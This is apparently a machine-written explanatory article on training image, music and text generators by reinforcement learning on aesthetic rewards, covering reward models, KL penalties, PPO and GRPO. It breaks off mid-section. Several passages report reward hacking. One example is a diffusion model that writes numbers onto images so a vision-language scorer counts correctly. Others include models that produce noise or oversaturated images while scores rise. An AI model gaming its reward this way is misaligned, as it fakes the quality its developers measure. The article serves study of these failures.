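# Training generative models by reinforcement learning on aesthetic rewards

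## Why creative generation is trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning on aesthetic rewards improves a generative model, a program that produces text, images, music or video on request. The model produces work, a scoring procedure rates the quality of each piece with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of work more likely. Developers do this after ordinary training on examples, when the model can already write a passable story or draw a passable picture. The approach grew out of 2017 experiments that trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of attempts. Work on pictures grew rapidly later. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 papers for 2019 and 2020 together and 91 from January 2024 through July 2025.

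### What imitation learns

For each request x, an image generator has a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible images y. When asked for a jazz festival poster, it draws one image at random from that distribution, so the same request made twice produces two different posters.

Supervised training shapes the distribution by imitation. Developers collect requests paired with finished works and adjust the model's parameters θ to raise

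$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

the log-probability that the model gives to the examples. (Many image generators learn instead to reconstruct training images from noisy copies, which is also imitation.) This gets a model a long way, and reinforcement learning normally starts from a model trained like this.

However, the sum counts every example equally. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of models that summarise Reddit posts, points out that the objective pushes a model to put probability on all human examples, including the poor ones. The objective also fails to distinguish errors that matter, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. If one training poster in a hundred is excellent, a perfect imitator will produce an excellent poster about one time in a hundred, and more data with the same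 mix will not change that fraction.

Creative work adds another difficulty, because the festival could have thousands of good posters and the training set contains perhaps one. The formula scores the model only on the probability it gives that poster, so giving probability to an equally good poster counts no more than giving it to a bad one.

Training only on the best work could help, but there is little of it, and commissioning more is slow. Imitation also limits a model to the skill of the people who supply the examples. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a model trained on written demonstrations as capped by the writing ability of the most skilled annotators. The same annotators can still judge which of two answers is better when both exceed what they could write, much as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting.

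### Training on scores

Reinforcement learning uses that second ability. The generator, viewed as a decision maker that assigns a probability to each next choice, is called the *policy*. For the festival request, it might produce ten posters, each called a *rollout*. *From Prompting to Composing* (2026), a paper on a poster-making system, reports using ten rollouts per input in its own training. Each rollout receives a number, the *reward*, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of poster that received higher rewards than the others.

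The reward can come from a reward model or a judge. A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgments to predict how people would rate or rank posters. A *judge* is a general language or vision-language model that developers prompt to score or compare posters, without training it on judgments for the task. Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and penalize the policy as its probabilities move away from that copy's.

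Reinforcement learning can train a policy to make better posters without examples of them, as long as a better poster scores higher when the policy generates one. The policy is therefore not limited by what annotators can produce, but it must happen to generate a better poster before the reward can reinforce it.

The OpenAI summaries give an early measure of how much training with rewards can help. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries and used them to train a reward model and then a policy. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries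 of the larger 6.7-billion-parameter policy roughly 65% of the time. The human-written summaries were also a weak standard of comparison, since they were whatever Reddit users had appended to their own posts.

### What is scarce, and what a verdict costs

A shortage of excellent work to imitate is easily confused with a shortage of human judgments of work, good or bad. Rewards help with the first shortage by drawing on judgments, so the method is worthwhile only if judgments are easier to obtain than excellent examples.

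In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained labellers write summaries of passages, mostly from novels, and choose between pairs of machine-written summaries. Choosing was three times as fast as writing. A policy trained on 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries, while 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 written summaries. For this task, then, comparisons were a better use of labellers' time once the model had learned the basics from examples, but much less obviously so before that.

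A threefold saving is useful but modest, and the ratio probably varies widely by medium. A designer may spend a day on a poster that a viewer can assess in seconds. The advantage is smaller for a novel, because the judge has to read it.

The larger saving comes from automating the scoring. A training run that generates ten posters for each of 100,000 requests needs a million scores. At a minute per poster, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to provide them, whereas a reward model needs only computing time. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PosterReward*, used an existing reward model called HPSv3 to score 0.8 million generated film posters as the first filter in building a dataset.

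Automated judging makes human judgments go further, but they are still in short supply. HPSv3 learned from 1.17 million human comparisons, in what Lai and colleagues describe as the largest preference dataset available for images. Even a dataset this large can contain few judgments of the kind of work a developer wants to train a model to produce. Graphic design, for example, makes up 9.9% of its content, compared with 29.4% for pictures of characters.

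It is less clear why training a reward model first should help. The policy could be trained directly on the human choices, and a reward model fitted to those choices cannot contain more information than they do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent exactly the same set of preferences. In practice, training a reward model first tends to work better. The paper's preferred explanation is that a rule for recognising good work is often simpler than a rule for producing it, so it can be learned more accurately from the same data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule of this kind. The paper tests this explanation mainly on summarisation and presents it as the hypothesis with the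 least evidence against it, which seems the right strength of claim.

For stories, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried to measure this difference, the generation-verification gap. Let G be the average quality of a single story from a model, and V(N) the average quality of the story that the same model picks out of N of its own. The gap exists if

$$V(N) - G > 0$$

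for some N. The experiment had the open-weight models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B compare every pair of their own stories and select the one with the most wins. The selected stories beat single draws more than half the time from N = 2 onwards. The margin grew with N and was larger for the bigger model. The weak point is the yardstick, since another language model, GPT-5.2, decided which stories were better. The result might partly reflect a taste that language models share. A separate check with human readers is more reassuring: they preferred the stories of a model trained on such self-comparisons to those of the original Qwen3-4B 70.5% of the time.

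### From taste to output, and where the chain breaks

In *PosterOmni* (2026), another poster system, the generator makes two posters for a request, a vision-language model filters the pairs, and annotators choose the poster that is more attractive and closer to the task. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the generator toward posters that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the difficulties of collecting human judgments, training the reward model and training the policy for language models. The same division applies to posters with little change.

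The judgments may fail to express what the user or artist wants. This is called *misspecification*, and it means that even an output with a perfect score would not be the desired result. Bad instructions to labellers can cause it. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose labellers judged a different quality from the one the researchers intended. The labellers rated the resulting summaries highly, but the researchers did not.

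It can also come from honest disagreement. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers in three language-model projects, and a single reward cannot represent the remaining disagreement. They also give an arithmetic example about comparisons that applies well to posters. Suppose every viewer values a safe poster at 1, while 40% of viewers value a daring one at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The daring poster has the higher average value, 4, but loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward built from those comparisons would score the safe one higher.

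Some developers regard this as the main defect of aesthetic training. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the team behind the image generator FLUX.1 Krea, which considers a model tuned on "global" user preference suboptimal. Black Forest Labs advertises an "opinionated" model without the oversaturated "AI look" in its release announcement, BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*. Both have a product to promote, but the complaint does not depend on that.

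A reward model can also mispredict sound human judgments. Lai and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of posters for which at least three of four professional annotators had agreed on the better one. HPSv3 picked that poster 72.9% of the time on a set with large quality differences, but only 41.2% of the time on a set of uniformly better posters, below the 50% expected by chance. Their own specialised model reached 86.0% on the harder set, but those test posters came from the same three generators as its training data, so some of its advantage may not carry over to posters from other generators.

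Mispredictions matter more in training than in a one-off test because training pushes the policy towards high scores. A poster's reward can be written as its real quality plus an error. Selecting the highest rewards from many attempts therefore favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. Once quality becomes hard to improve, exploiting the errors may be the easier way to raise the reward further. In *reward hacking*, the reward rises through this exploitation while the quality it was meant to measure stagnates or falls. Motwani and colleagues show this pattern in fiction writing. When they trained a model against a fixed list of criteria, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve.

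A more accurate reward model reduces reward hacking but doesn't fix misspecification, because it predicts the wrong judgments more accurately. Keeping the policy close to the reference model limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

Using a model in place of human judges can add a step between people's preferences and the trained generator. *PosterCraft* (2025) generated five posters for each of about 20,000 prompts and used HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3, to pick the best and worst of each five. No person judged those posters, so HPSv2's errors enter the training data as if they were human preferences. On Lai and colleagues' harder set, HPSv2 agreed with the annotators 43.7% of the time.

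### Verifiable and aesthetic rewards

Mathematics and programming avoid much of this because a short program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run generated code against tests, and return pass or fail. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, write that such *verifiable rewards* remove the need to collect preferences and train a reward model. A policy can still exploit flaws in the checker, but the reward doesn't depend on predicting anyone's opinion. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on storytelling, argues that rewards for creative writing are hard to design because no such ground truth exists. Human feedback is most useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", a phrase *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) repeats from earlier work.

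Only some qualities of a poster can be checked against a correct answer, such as whether a festival's date is spelt correctly. *From Prompting to Composing* rewards correct text and, for every element, the overlap between its actual and intended positions. If a single text element is wrong, the part of the reward for correct sentences is zero for the whole image. None of this measures whether the poster looks good.

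*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) extends rule-based rewards further into aesthetics. Its reward is the plain average of five measures that a program computes from the finished slide: aspect ratio, sufficient white space, absence of collisions between elements, visual balance and readable fonts. This avoids the instability of learned critics, and anyone can see what the score contains. It also risks misspecification, because the measures mostly describe what bad slides get wrong. A dull deck can satisfy all of them, and a good designer sometimes crowds a slide on purpose, which they would penalize.

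Current practice mixes the two. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, covers training on websites, games, slides and 3D scenes. For tasks that replicate an existing design, the developers rely mainly on rule-based measures such as pixel similarity. Open-ended tasks have many valid solutions, and the developers judge that fixed rules alone cannot capture aesthetic quality across them. For these tasks, they score each design against written criteria for basics such as working code and an intact layout, and compare designs within a group to reward the more attractive ones.

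## Generation as a sequence of decisions

A reward scores a finished poster, but a generator makes the poster through many small choices. To make high-scoring posters more likely, a training algorithm needs a record of which choices the generator made and how probable each one was. Researchers usually describe generation as a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a sequential decision problem in reinforcement learning.

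### States, actions and a final score

The *state* is all the information available to the policy when it makes a choice, and the *action* is that choice. The *transition* is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. A reward can follow any action, but creative work usually has only a *terminal reward*, which follows the last action, because there is little point in scoring an unfinished piece.

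For a language model writing a story, the state is the request plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The transition appends the token to the text. The probability of a whole story y for a request x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where π is the policy, s_t the state before choice t and a_t the action. A language model computes each factor as it writes, so the probability of the complete story costs almost nothing extra.

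Music, drawing and diffusion fit the same template:

| Medium | State | Action | Transition | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Request and text so far | Next token | Append the token | Score of the finished text |
| Music | Notes so far | Next note | Append the note | Score of the finished melody |
| Drawing | Canvas, or drawing program so far | Next stroke, or next line of code | Paint the stroke, or add the line | Score of the finished picture |
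| Diffusion | Prompt, time step and noisy image | Slightly cleaner image | The cleaner image replaces the noisy one | Score of the final image |

Researchers have some freedom in choosing what counts as one action. A language model that paints a watercolour by writing code chooses one token at a time, but it is often more natural to treat each line of code as an action.

### Melodies and brush strokes

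*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) was an early test in music. It began with a small network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network's melodies wandered, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The researchers turned advice from a composition textbook into rewards, including ones for staying in key, starting on the tonic, resolving large leaps and repeating motifs. They gave some of these rewards before the melody ended. A frozen copy of the original network served as the reference model.

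The researchers tried three training algorithms. With the best two, repeated notes almost disappeared and the share of notes in a motif rose from 5.9% to about 75%. Results on other targets got worse. The number of melodies with a single highest note fell, which the researchers attributed to the size of the rewards. A unique highest or lowest note added 3 points at the end of the melody, while each excessive repetition subtracted 100.

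In 192 paired ratings, listeners significantly preferred the melodies of all three tuned networks to those of the original network. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes almost the same probabilities as random notes. Listeners did not rate that network, so the study does not show how much of their preference for the tuned melodies came from staying near the frozen copy.

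*Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPIRAL, a policy that draws by controlling a digital brush. Each action combines eight choices, including where the stroke bends and ends, its colour, the brush size and the pressure. SPIRAL had 20 strokes to reproduce a photograph of a face. Painting software rendered the strokes, and a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, supplied the reward.

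SPIRAL needed no recordings of people drawing, but its results depended heavily on the choice of reward. Rewarding the policy for a small pixel-by-pixel difference from the target picture led to a larger pixel difference than rewarding it with the discriminator's score, so a reward that describes the goal exactly can still be a poor one to train on.

### Denoising as a series of choices

A diffusion model starts from random noise x_T and removes a little of the noise from the whole image at each of T steps until it reaches a clean image x_0. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) showed how to treat these steps as decisions and train the model on an arbitrary reward. Fan and Lee had already used a similar derivation, but only with rewards from a discriminator.

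The obstacle was the probability of a finished image. A model could reach the same poster from countless patterns of starting noise and through countless intermediate images, and the poster's probability includes every route:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\, dx_{1:T},$$

where c is the prompt. Computing this integral exactly is not feasible. Ordinary diffusion training avoids the problem by optimizing an approximation.

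A single step is much easier. Given the current noisy image, the network predicts a mean μ_θ for the next one, and the sampler adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise whose variance σ_t² is known in advance:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The log-probability of the image that the sampler actually drew (strictly, its log-density) is therefore

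$$-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps. The state was the prompt, the time step and the current noisy image, and the action was the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward was zero at every step except the last, so the total reward of a sequence was the reward of its final image, and a policy that earned more on average also produced higher-scoring images on average. Training records the steps the model took, so it can add up the log-probabilities along that sequence and ignore all other sequences.

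The alternative at the time was to treat the entire image as one action. The model generated a batch of images and then repeated its ordinary training on them, with more weight on those that scored well. This method relied on the approximate likelihood, and it earned lower rewards than the step-by-step method on every task in the comparison for the same number of scored images. The step-by-step method also used fresher samples, since it collected 256 images per round while the alternative collected 10,000. To check whether this explained the difference, Black and colleagues varied how often the alternative gathered new samples, and it still earned lower rewards.

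They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, on four rewards. The simplest two used the size of the image file after JPEG compression, which they minimized in one experiment and maximized in another. The third predicted aesthetic quality, using a linear model from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets. The model was fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The fourth measured whether a picture matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt.

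The model rewarded for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed the animal that remained, while the model rewarded for aesthetic quality moved from naturalistic pictures towards artistic drawings. The average aesthetic score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images, although this is based on only 50 samples of one prompt. Training on 45 animals also changed pictures of animals and household objects outside the training set.

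The pictures became more faithful to prompts such as an animal riding a bike or washing dishes. Almost all of them also became more cartoon-like, although nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have shown animals doing such things mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. They did not test which explanation was right.

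With longer training, the models began to exploit weaknesses in the rewards. This is reward hacking, which Black and colleagues call *over-optimization*. The model trained to produce large files eventually produced noise instead of recognizable content. In a counting experiment, the researchers asked for a given number of animals, and the model learned to write something like that number on the picture. LLaVA read the lettering, and the reward went up. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

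Black and colleagues had no general way to keep a model from deteriorating during training. For the results they displayed, they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before it began to deteriorate. The pictures therefore show what the method can do when a person chooses where to stop, and a developer who let training continue unchecked would have seen worse ones.

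Later work found that the method also reduced variety. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) applied it to a generator of celebrity faces. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the faces clustered around the original model's best-scoring face. To find out which steps were responsible, the researchers started each image with the trained model and switched to the original partway through. The early, noisiest steps had the greatest effect, which makes sense because they settle the overall structure of a face, while later steps fill in details. The researchers therefore concentrated the training on later parts of the process.

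### Any scorer will do, at a price

The main attraction of this formulation is that it needs only a number from the scorer. If a scorer is *differentiable*, a developer can compute how a small change to each pixel would change the score and pass that information directly to the generator. Many useful scorers, such as JPEG file size or a person choosing a favourite, are not differentiable. Reinforcement learning can still use them because it adjusts the probabilities of the policy's own choices, which the policy can always compute. SPIRAL benefited in the same way, because its painting software was not differentiable either.

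The drawback is that one number has to guide many choices. Suppose a 1,000-token story has an excellent opening and a weak ending, and a judge gives it 5 out of 10. The score doesn't show where the story went wrong, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Training addresses this statistically, because good choices appear more often in high-scoring rollouts than in low-scoring ones, but the pattern may take many rollouts to emerge.

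When SPIRAL painted faces, the second half of its strokes tended to cover the first half completely. Ganin and colleagues suspected that credit assignment was the cause, and Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019) found strong support for this in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*. When they rewarded only the finished picture, the policy learned to make meaningful use of only about the last 15 to 60 strokes, however many it had.

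Their solution was to score the canvas after every stroke and reward the change. If D_t is the discriminator's score after stroke t, the reward for that stroke is D_t − D_{t−1}, and over a whole drawing these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (D_t - D_{t-1}) = D_T - D_0.$$

The total reward depends only on the finished picture and the blank canvas, so the best policy is unchanged, but each stroke now gets its own feedback. With this change, the policy made good use of up to 1,000 strokes.

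Mellor and colleagues got their best results by also giving less weight to future rewards. This changes the goal by favouring strokes that improve the picture immediately, whereas a painter sometimes has to make a picture look worse before it looks better. In practice, the policy painted a face's eyes, nose and mouth within the first few strokes and then refined them.

The intermediate steps of a diffusion model are harder to score than its final image, because most aesthetic scorers expect a clean picture. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worked with fast generators that need only one to four steps. These generators can predict the final image well from any step, so the researchers scored the predictions. To save computation, they scored only some steps and estimated the rest from how similar the predictions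 were. The approach depends on good predictions, which are more plausible for fast generators than for ordinary diffusion models at early steps.

Better credit assignment does not help when the policy rarely produces good work to reinforce. If one poster in 1,000 has the quality a developer wants, a batch of ten rollouts has about a 1% chance of containing one. Black and colleagues used some prompts on which the original model never succeeded, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". They expected that training on this prompt alone would have achieved very little. The model improved on it only because what it learned from easier prompts carried over. A developer can't count on such transfer for every rare quality.

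### Staying near the reference model

Even with perfect credit assignment and a perfect reward, maximizing the average reward can eliminate variety, because the objective gives no credit for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring output, or chooses among outputs that tie for the top score. If one linocut scores slightly higher than every other festival poster, the best policy gives that linocut to everyone who asks for a festival poster.

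The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first term is the expected reward for a given request. The second contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the policy and the reference model have identical probabilities and large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Jaques and colleagues used the same objective for melodies, apart from an overall scaling.

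There is an exact formula for the policy that maximizes J. The following derivation appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), among other places. Start by bringing both terms into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, except that it may not add up to 1. Dividing by its total fixes that:

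$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting Zπ* for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. It gives each output its reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalized so that the probabilities sum to 1.

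Suppose a generator makes festival posters in three styles. Under the reference model, 70% are flat illustrations, 25% are photo collages and 5% are linocuts, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. With β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.70e¹ ≈ 1.90, 0.25e^1.5 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05e² ≈ 0.37. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.39, gives the β = 1 column below.

| Style | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
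|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat illustration | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Photo collage | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Linocut | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.967 |

At β = 1, linocuts become about twice as common, but most posters are still flat illustrations and the average reward rises only from 1.18 to 1.27. At β = 0.1, the average reward is 1.98, close to the maximum, and nearly every poster is a linocut.

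The change is so drastic because β appears in an exponent. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one style against another by about 2.7 at β = 1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that works with one reward model may therefore be far too weak for another with a wider scale.

Styles with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If all three styles scored 2.0, flat illustrations would still outnumber linocuts by 14 to 1 at any β. The optimum also keeps every output that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in a very weak sense, because flat illustrations survive at β = 0.1 but make up roughly one in 1,600 posters.

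There is also little to stop training from going past the formula's optimum and losing the remaining variety. At β = 0.1, the objective is about 1.704 at the optimum and 1.700 for a policy that makes only linocuts. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a related weakness: the penalty applies to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not to the loss of good ones. In the poster example, a policy that made only flat illustrations would have a KL divergence of 0.36, compared with 3.0 for one that made only linocuts.

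Real models may also be unable to represent the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with toy sequence models and a reward that depends only on whether an output is valid. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of outputs were valid on average, but they varied very little. Other policies of the same simple form came closer to the intended distribution, though only 43% of outputs were valid for the one the paper tested for validity. It is unclear how far this applies to large generators, since they can represent far more distributions.

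Korbak and colleagues prefer to interpret the optimum as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior belief about what an output should look like, the exponentiated reward is new evidence, and π* is the result of combining them. They think the method works mainly because it aims at a sensible distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward. As support, they note that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades a model, whereas methods that aim at a target distribution but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning do comparably well.

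This reading lets a developer ask separately whether π* is the distribution they want and whether training gets close to it. If a model makes only linocuts, either the target or the training could be at fault. In the poster example with β = 0.1, the target itself is 97% linocuts, so a better training algorithm would not bring the other styles back.

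## How a reward changes the model

The formula for π* describes the ideal result of training, but a developer can't calculate it for a real generator because Z contains a term for every possible poster. Training instead changes the generator's parameters θ in small steps, which developers choose in four main ways. Policy gradients change the probabilities of choices the policy made. Group-relative methods do this too, but score each output relative to others for the same prompt. Direct backpropagation passes the scorer's derivatives to the generator. Direct preference optimization trains the generator on stored pairs of outputs, without a separate scorer.

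### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method needs a batch of rollouts, a reward for each one and the log-probabilities of the choices that produced them. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

A developer can therefore sample some posters, multiply the gradient of each poster's log-probability by its reward, and average the results.

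If every reward lies between 5 and 7, this formula raises the probability of every sampled poster, but pushes harder on the better ones. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average reward, makes the estimate much less noisy. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities always sum to 1. The difference A = r − b is the *advantage*. Training then makes posters with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

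In a diffusion model, a positive advantage moves the network's predicted mean at each step towards the image the sampler drew at that step, and a negative advantage moves it away. Every step in a rollout gets the same advantage because the finished image has only one score.

The estimates are still noisy. Liang and colleagues note that REINFORCE, the original version of the method, has high variance, so two batches of posters can produce very different updates. Many systems reduce the variance with a *value network*, or critic, which predicts the expected reward from each state to supply a more precise baseline, but the critic is another large model to train and keep in memory.

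Generating posters is slow, so developers like to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that made the posters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with an *importance ratio* ρ, which divides a choice's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that made it. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective as

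$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The clip function restricts ρ to a narrow range. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good choice's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops rewarding decreases in a bad choice's probability once it falls to 0.8 times its old value. Taking the minimum still allows corrections: if a bad choice has become 1.3 times as probable, the unclipped term applies and pushes its probability back down.

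Clipping limits the change from one batch, but not the total change. A choice that becomes 1.2 times as probable with each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable as at the start. Developers therefore usually still need a KL penalty towards the reference model.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the practical drawbacks of this approach: training is unstable, every update needs fresh samples from the current model, several large models have to run at once, and the policy can exploit flaws in the reward model.

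### Comparing rollouts within a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for language models in 2024, does without the critic. The policy makes G outputs for the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

GRPO otherwise uses PPO's clipped objective. It needs less memory than PPO because it has no critic, but it requires several outputs per prompt and learns nothing from a group whose outputs all get the same score.

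Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts on a common scale, so that a prompt with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the update. It also discards information about how much the posters differ. Consider two groups of four:

| | Poster 1 | Poster 2 | Poster 3 | Poster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in group A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Rewards in group B | 6.00 | 6.01 | 6.01 | 6.02 |
| Advantages in either group | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |

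In group A, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.707. In group B, the standard deviation is 0.00707, so a difference of 0.01 from the mean counts as much as a difference of 1 does in group A. If the scorer's typical error is 0.05, the ranking in group B is mostly noise, yet the policy receives as strong a signal from it as it does from group A.

Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel over many groups, consistent errors add up. A scorer with a slight bias towards saturated colours will repeatedly score the more saturated poster higher when two are nearly tied, and normalization turns each small difference in score into a large advantage.

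Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an *illusory advantage* and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, on two reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With the second, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and the images deteriorated sooner with it, which fits the explanation, although two reward models are a small sample.

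Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,x_i \text{ beats } x_j\,].$$

GRPO then normalizes the win rates like any other reward. The original model scored 61.3 on UniGenBench, the paper's own test of how well images follow prompts. Training on UnifiedReward scores raised this to 63.6, while training on win rates instead raised it to 69.5. The largest gains over UnifiedReward were in rendering text (34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1). The images also kept the original model's visual style. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, graded the benchmark, and its judgments matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of a sample.

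The gains are more convincing than Wang and colleagues' explanation for them, which is that win rates have a wider spread than raw scores. Normalization divides by the spread, which removes that difference. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 however much or little the images differ, so even a near-tie produces a strong signal. Comparisons probably help because a model can pick the better of two similar images more reliably than it can score each one, and because extreme scores don't distort a ranking.

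One of the paper's experiments separates the two changes by keeping UnifiedReward's scores but converting them into win rates. This greatly reduced the dark drift, so ranking makes training more stable. But it raised the benchmark score only from 63.6 to 64.3, so most of the benchmark improvement came from the pairwise model.

Comparing outputs in pairs takes longer than scoring each one, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. With groups of 8, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step with comparisons and 3 seconds with scores. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds and 5 seconds. Training was fairly robust to errors in the comparisons. After the researchers reversed a random 10% of the verdicts, the benchmark score was still 67.9.

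### Making a flow model random

Many current image generators, including FLUX.1-dev, are *flow-matching* models, and GRPO doesn't work on them as they stand. Training a flow model mixes a clean image x₀ with pure noise x₁,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

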